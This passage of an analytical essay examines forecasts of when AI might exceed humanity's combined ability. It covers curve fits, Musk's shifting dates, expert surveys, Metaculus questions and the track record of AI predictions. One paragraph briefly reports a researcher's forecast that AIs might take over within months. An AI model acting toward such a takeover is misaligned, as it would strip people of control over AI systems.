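Even if one of these curves were correct, it would give only the rate at which technology passes turning points. The combined-humanity threshold concerns how much one intelligence can do, so to date it from the curve, a forecaster must also assume how much each turning point adds to that ability.

Take the second fit of Grinin and colleagues, and suppose that an AI equals one person in 2026. The curve then implies 3.32 × ln(80/(2106 − t)) transitions between 2026 and year t. The AI needs an 8.3-billionfold increase, and the date of the crossing depends on the assumed gain from each transition:

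| Gain from each transition | Transitions needed | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 3.3 | 2076 |
| 10 times | 9.9 | 2102 |
| 2 times | 33 | less than two days before t0 |

Nobody has measured this gain, and it can't be inferred from a list of phases. In the last row, the crossing also falls where Grinin and colleagues say the curve no longer applies. If technological change began to slow well before 2106, an AI that gained only a factor of two from each transition might never reach the crossing.

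The transitions are also changes in technology as a whole. Farming, steam and medicine made everyone more capable, and a faster rate of such changes would raise humanity's combined ability along with the AI's. The curve doesn't measure the gap between them. A world with thousands of competing AIs could pass dozens of turning points in a decade without any single intelligence coming close to matching all the others combined.

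Some writers nevertheless treat the fitted dates as evidence about AI. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), in *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The world is on the threshold of the technological singularity"), put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one, because those years coincide with the dates of the "evolutionary singularity". These are different events, since human-level AI is at most the any-human threshold and the evolutionary singularity is a point where a formula becomes infinite. The milestones behind the formula end in the 1990s, before anyone had trained a large language model, so the coincidence adds very little to what AI researchers can already see. The forecast also fits poorly with Korotayev's earlier view that evolution starts to slow down at this point.

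### The date of 2114

The origin of another date linked to the acceleration of technology, 2114, is unclear. None of the fits above produces it, although it falls within Korotayev's range of about 2076 to 2136. That range is for the end of acceleration, so even if 2114 came from it, it would not be a date for one intelligence exceeding all of humanity combined.

If an AI matches one person in 2026, it must double 33 times in 88 years to reach humanity's total in 2114. That is one doubling every 2.7 years, or growth of about 30 per cent a year. If humanity's own output doubles every 15 years in the meantime, the AI must double every 2.3 years. Under the square-root rule, with humanity's output constant and each copy of the AI improving, one doubling every 5.3 years is enough.

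None of these speeds is remarkable compared with the growth of computer hardware. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for decades, and the world's stock of AI chips has recently doubled every seven months. A forecaster who gives 2114 therefore expects AI's output to grow more slowly than computer hardware has. That could be right if extra hardware brings ever smaller gains, or if AI continues to do well only on tasks whose results can be checked.

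A forecast of 2114 that assumes acceleration requires an even slower start. Suppose each doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the one before. For the 33rd doubling to finish in 2114, the first would have to take 5.4 years and the last about one. AI's output would then grow by only 14 per cent a year at first, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly AI has taken over programming work since 2025. Anyone who believes in both acceleration and the 2114 date has to explain why the next few years should be so slow, or start the count much later than 2026.

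## Dates from judgement

Another way to date the singularity is to ask people, who can weigh many kinds of evidence that a fitted curve leaves out. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has repeatedly predicted when AI will exceed all of humanity combined. Surveys and forecasting platforms have asked thousands of other people for dates, but mostly for less extreme milestones.

### Musk's dates since 2024

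At Davos on 22 January 2026, Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. He expected it to be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

He had made similar forecasts since March 2024, when he posted the dates that appear in Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024). These are the main versions:

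| Stated | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans together |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 2025 | 2029 |
| April 2024 | End of 2025 | 2029 |
| October 2024 | 2025 or 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| December 2024 | End of 2025 | Perhaps 2027 or 2028, almost certainly by 2030 |
| January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | No date | About 2031 |
| September 2026 | End of 2027, or 2028 | No date |

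Musk gave the October 2024 figures in an interview in Riyadh, reported by Fortune (2024). He said there would be "probably three years" between AI that can do anything one human can and AI that can do what all humans can do combined. The Russian site iXBT reported the September 2026 forecast, a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026) ("AI will surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027").

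Both of Musk's dates have slipped. Over two and a half years, his date for AI surpassing any one human moved two or three years later, and the original date of 2025 passed without such an AI. His date for AI surpassing everyone moved from 2029 to about 2031, so it was about five years away in both March 2024 and July 2026. Musk sounded no less sure as the dates moved. Shortly before Davos, he told an interviewer he was "confident" that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030 (Fortune, 2026).

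Musk has also changed what he is comparing. Fortune (2024) reported his April 2024 forecast as AI smarter than every human on earth, but *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him more fully as referring to the "total amount of sort of sentient compute", which is a count of hardware. Musk thought that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year, which would multiply it by 100,000 in five years. Epoch AI has since estimated a doubling time of seven months, which gives about 380-fold growth in five years. At that slower rate, the computing power of the world's AI chips would match that of all human brains in about 2031 by Carlsmith's central estimate, which is close to Musk's current date.

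In July 2026 Elon Musk told The Economist that AI might exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in around five years, as quoted in Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026). His date may be for machines as a group rather than a single intelligence, because "AI" could mean every AI system in the world, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* paraphrases him with the plural "systems".

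Musk's two dates are three or four years apart. If only one copy of the AI is running, 33 doublings in four years would require one every 44 days, about twice as fast as the fastest trend METR has measured. If the AI started with 50 million copies, it would need only 7.4 more doublings, and each could take six and a half months. Musk's interval is therefore plausible only if the first AI to surpass every individual human can soon run in very large numbers.

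### The announcement of November 2026

On 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Musk posted that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and welcomed his readers to the Singularity, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. He did not define superintelligence. The News International's *Elon Musk worried about superhuman AI take over*, an article about one of his earlier forecasts, says that people often use "superhuman" for AI smarter than any one person at any given task and "superintelligent" for AI smarter than all people put together. If Musk meant the word in that second sense, his post would imply that the event he had expected in five years arrived in four months.

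Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes a reader's answer that the teenager has had 17 years of training. That is a fair point about how efficiently people learn, but robots still cannot do the child's tasks. LeCun's objection defeats any claim that AI now exceeds people at everything, but it has less force against a claim limited to mental work. The stronger objection to that claim is that AI still does badly at open-ended research.

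A proof is also weak evidence of abilities far from mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility of an AI that solves the hardest mathematical problems but still struggles to plan a wedding.

### Others who count everyone together

In April 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, described what he called the "San Francisco consensus", the view that computers smarter than the sum of humans will exist within six years, or by 2031. He was reporting a view common among people who build AI, so his date is not independent of theirs.

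Sam Altman gave an earlier date at a summit in India in February 2026, saying that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. This is again the plain sum, counting all data centres together, including those of OpenAI's competitors. If three companies had equal shares of the machine total, each would have about a third as much capacity as humanity when the two totals were equal.

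Other forecasts sound similar but fall short of the threshold. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said in October 2024 that AI 10,000 times as smart as a human would exist by 2035. If "10,000 times as smart" means doing the work of 10,000 people, it would take 830,000 such AIs to match humanity by the plain sum. In 2023 OpenAI thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. A corporation with two million workers employs about one in 4,000 of the world's people.

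The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AIs might take over within six to twelve months, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A takeover could come long before AI matched everyone's combined output, for the reasons Amodei gives in his argument about a country of geniuses, so Christiano's forecast is not evidence that AI will cross the combined-humanity threshold equally early.

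### What surveys and platforms have asked

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider whether this is feasible, even if nobody adopts the machines. In December 2024, researchers gave it a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2042.

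This definition compares machines with workers task by task, so it is close to the any-human threshold. It may be a little weaker, since "human workers" could mean ordinary workers rather than the best.

Survey dates depend heavily on how the question is worded, as well as on what researchers know about AI. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* and others when machines could do every *occupation*. The forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two events should be close together, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Perhaps respondents imagine a surgeon's whole job when asked about occupations, but something much smaller when asked about tasks.

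The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts answered a more detailed question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), the question required AGI to outperform top-decile professionals in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median year was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 rather than later or never. Someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century would reach even odds only when the panel's conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent, which is after 2050.

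Even this AGI does not have to be better than the best person at anything. A system just above the 90th percentile of accountants would still be worse than nearly a tenth of them.

Metaculus has asked about two AI systems, each defined by a fixed set of tests. The "weakly general" AI must, among other things, pass a fairly easy conversation test, do well in a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game quickly. The "general" AI must pass a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it, assemble a model car, answer exam questions in many subjects, and write programs. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the second question, including its condition that "at least some humans" can complete all the tests, so a system could pass without beating the best person at any of them.

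In July 2026 the Metaculus medians were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. About a year earlier, the median for the weaker system in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had been May 2027. The date slipped by nearly sixteen months while AI was improving quickly. This may be partly because one system has to pass every test and somebody has to run them, and companies have little reason to test a chatbot on an old video game. The date for the general system hardly moved. In August 2025 the median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, but forecasters were very unsure of it, and the middle half of the probability ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

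The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, breaks the path to superintelligence into milestones:

- an automated coder, which can replace all the programmers at an AI company;
- a superhuman AI researcher, which can fully automate AI research;
- an AI that at least matches the top experts at virtually all mental tasks;
- artificial superintelligence, whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

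Lee reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo expected the automated coder in 2028. The group moved its dates forward in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. thezvi disagrees with the group and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, though "not so far under". Even the last milestone compares the AI with the best individuals rather than with all of humanity combined.

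Some forecasts of AGI include no test for whether it has arrived. Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes the yearly *State of AI Report*, predicted in October 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2027, without defining it. He grades his old predictions, and of the ten he made the year before, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee objects that nobody will be able to grade the AGI prediction.

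Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, changed his forecast on 25 November 2026 after keeping it steady for nearly two decades, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that he raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. His forecast has been for "minimal" AGI, which can do the mental tasks that people typically can. He expects AI that matches the most exceptional human minds to come later.

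### From human level to everyone

A forecaster could date the combined-humanity threshold by taking a date for human-level AI and adding an estimate of the time between the two. Metaculus has asked about a similar interval. A February 2025 copy of its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* lists a median of 42.2 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, and 19.7 months to a superintelligent "oracle", which answers questions. Adding 42.2 months to the weak AGI date at that time, October 2027, gives April 2031. With the median weak AGI date as of July 2026, the result is early 2032.

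April 2031 is very close to Musk's date, but it refers to a different event. Metaculus requires a superintelligence to equal or beat the best humans in every domain, so 2031 or 2032 would be a date for the any-human threshold. The sum is also only rough, because the median of a total generally differs from the sum of the medians, and forecasters may expect a shorter interval if weak AGI comes late.

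To get from a human-level system to one that matches all of humanity, a forecaster needs to know how many copies can run and how fast progress continues. Suppose that in early 2032 the owner can run 50 million copies, each with the output of one person. If we simply add their outputs together, the total would match that of today's population in mid-2034 if it doubled every four months, or in mid-2039 if it doubled every year. If each copy already worked at 100 times human speed, less than one doubling would remain. The interval could therefore be a few months or many years, depending on numbers that the Metaculus question does not cover.

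AI Impacts has asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and to estimate the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". In its 2022 survey, the median answers were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. A smooth curve through those points reaches 50 per cent after about 21 years, which would be 2063 if counted from 2042. Researchers seemed to expect a much slower transition than Metaculus forecasters did, though "vastly better" is a stricter standard and the researchers answered before ChatGPT came out. Like the Metaculus question, this one leaves out the number of copies.

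### The record of AI predictions

Most early predictions of human-level AI were much too early. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Vinge's forecast has held up better. In 1993 he thought the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He added a window of 2005 to 2030 because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. That window has not yet closed, and his forecast now looks reasonable, though it looked wild for most of the years since he made it.

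Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and recent predictions were similar to older ones that had already failed.

A forecast of 15 to 25 years is short enough to interest an audience, but few people will check it when the time comes. Musk's five-year forecast is easier to check, to his credit, but he also keeps moving the date back so that the event stays the same number of years away. The collection of forecasts is also biased, since people who think that AI is centuries away rarely publish a date. Surveys partly avoid this bias by asking everyone on a list, although people with strong views are probably more likely to answer.

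AI Impacts' dates have moved earlier, the opposite pattern to Musk's. Its 50 per cent year was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, a shift of 18 years in about two and a half years. If forecasts were unbiased, they would be about as likely to move later as earlier, so a run in one direction suggests that researchers had been reacting too slowly, though three surveys are too few to prove it.

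The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence, because it can compare forecasts with results. In a tournament it ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

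The Riemann Hypothesis is an even more striking case. According to thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July and 2035 just before Alpöge announced his. Many forecasters do not update their entries, so an up-to-date median would have been somewhat earlier. Five weeks before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested "maybe 2050". In about a week after it, the price of a bet that someone would settle another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to over 50. thezvi considers the original price too low and the new one an overreaction.

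Forecasters have therefore erred in both directions, and I think the type of event explains much of the difference. They underestimated AI on mathematics and benchmarks, where results can be checked and companies can train for them, but overestimated it when they predicted that one machine would do everything a person can. Exceeding all of humanity combined is more like the second type of event, because it requires breadth as well as exceptional ability. The institute's evidence is a good reason to expect AI to beat experts' forecasts in programming, but a weaker reason to move the date for exceeding humanity as a whole earlier by the same number of years.

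The forecasters who give the earliest dates often have money at stake. Fortune noted that xAI was reportedly seeking new funding when Musk spoke in Riyadh. It had earlier pointed out that his forecasts are often premature, "especially when they revolve around products he is trying to sell", such as self-driving Teslas. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, thinks Musk keeps moving the date and repeating the prediction because it raises his companies' share prices. Marcus twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and says he got no answer.

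Executives' forecasts can be right even if they have a motive to exaggerate. They see models months before the public does and can bring the event closer by spending money on it, which is why The Economist thinks Musk's predictions deserve attention. Researchers with less to gain have also moved their dates earlier. But I would give a seller's forecast much less weight than the surveys when it is years earlier than everyone else's and the seller has already missed one deadline.

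The table below lists the forecasts, starting with those that use all of humanity combined as the measure. The forecasts from Kurzweil and from Grinin and colleagues are based on curves rather than judgement, and are included for comparison. The table omits the date of 2114 because its source is unclear.

| Who | When stated | Event | AI compared with | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | February 2026 | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | Everyone together | Possibly by end of 2028 |
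| Schmidt, reporting others | April 2025 | Computers smarter than the sum of humans | Everyone together | By 2031 |
| Musk | July 2026 | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | Everyone together | About 2031 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A year's new hardware has a billion times humanity's computation | Everyone together | 2045 |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Each person | Probably by 2000 |
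| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Mostly one person | 2005–2030 |
| Musk | September 2026 | AI surpasses people in all fields | Each person | End of 2027, or 2028 |
| Son | October 2024 | AI 10,000 times as smart as a human | One person | By 2035 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Workers, task by task | 2042 (50% chance) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AGI | Top-decile professionals | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
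| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI | Some people, on set tests | October 2032 (median) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Some people, on easier tests | August 2028 (median) |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | An AI company's programmers | 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | A typical person | By 2028 (65% chance) |
| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI | Not defined | 2027 |
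| Grinin and colleagues | 2020 | End of technological acceleration | Nobody | 2106 |
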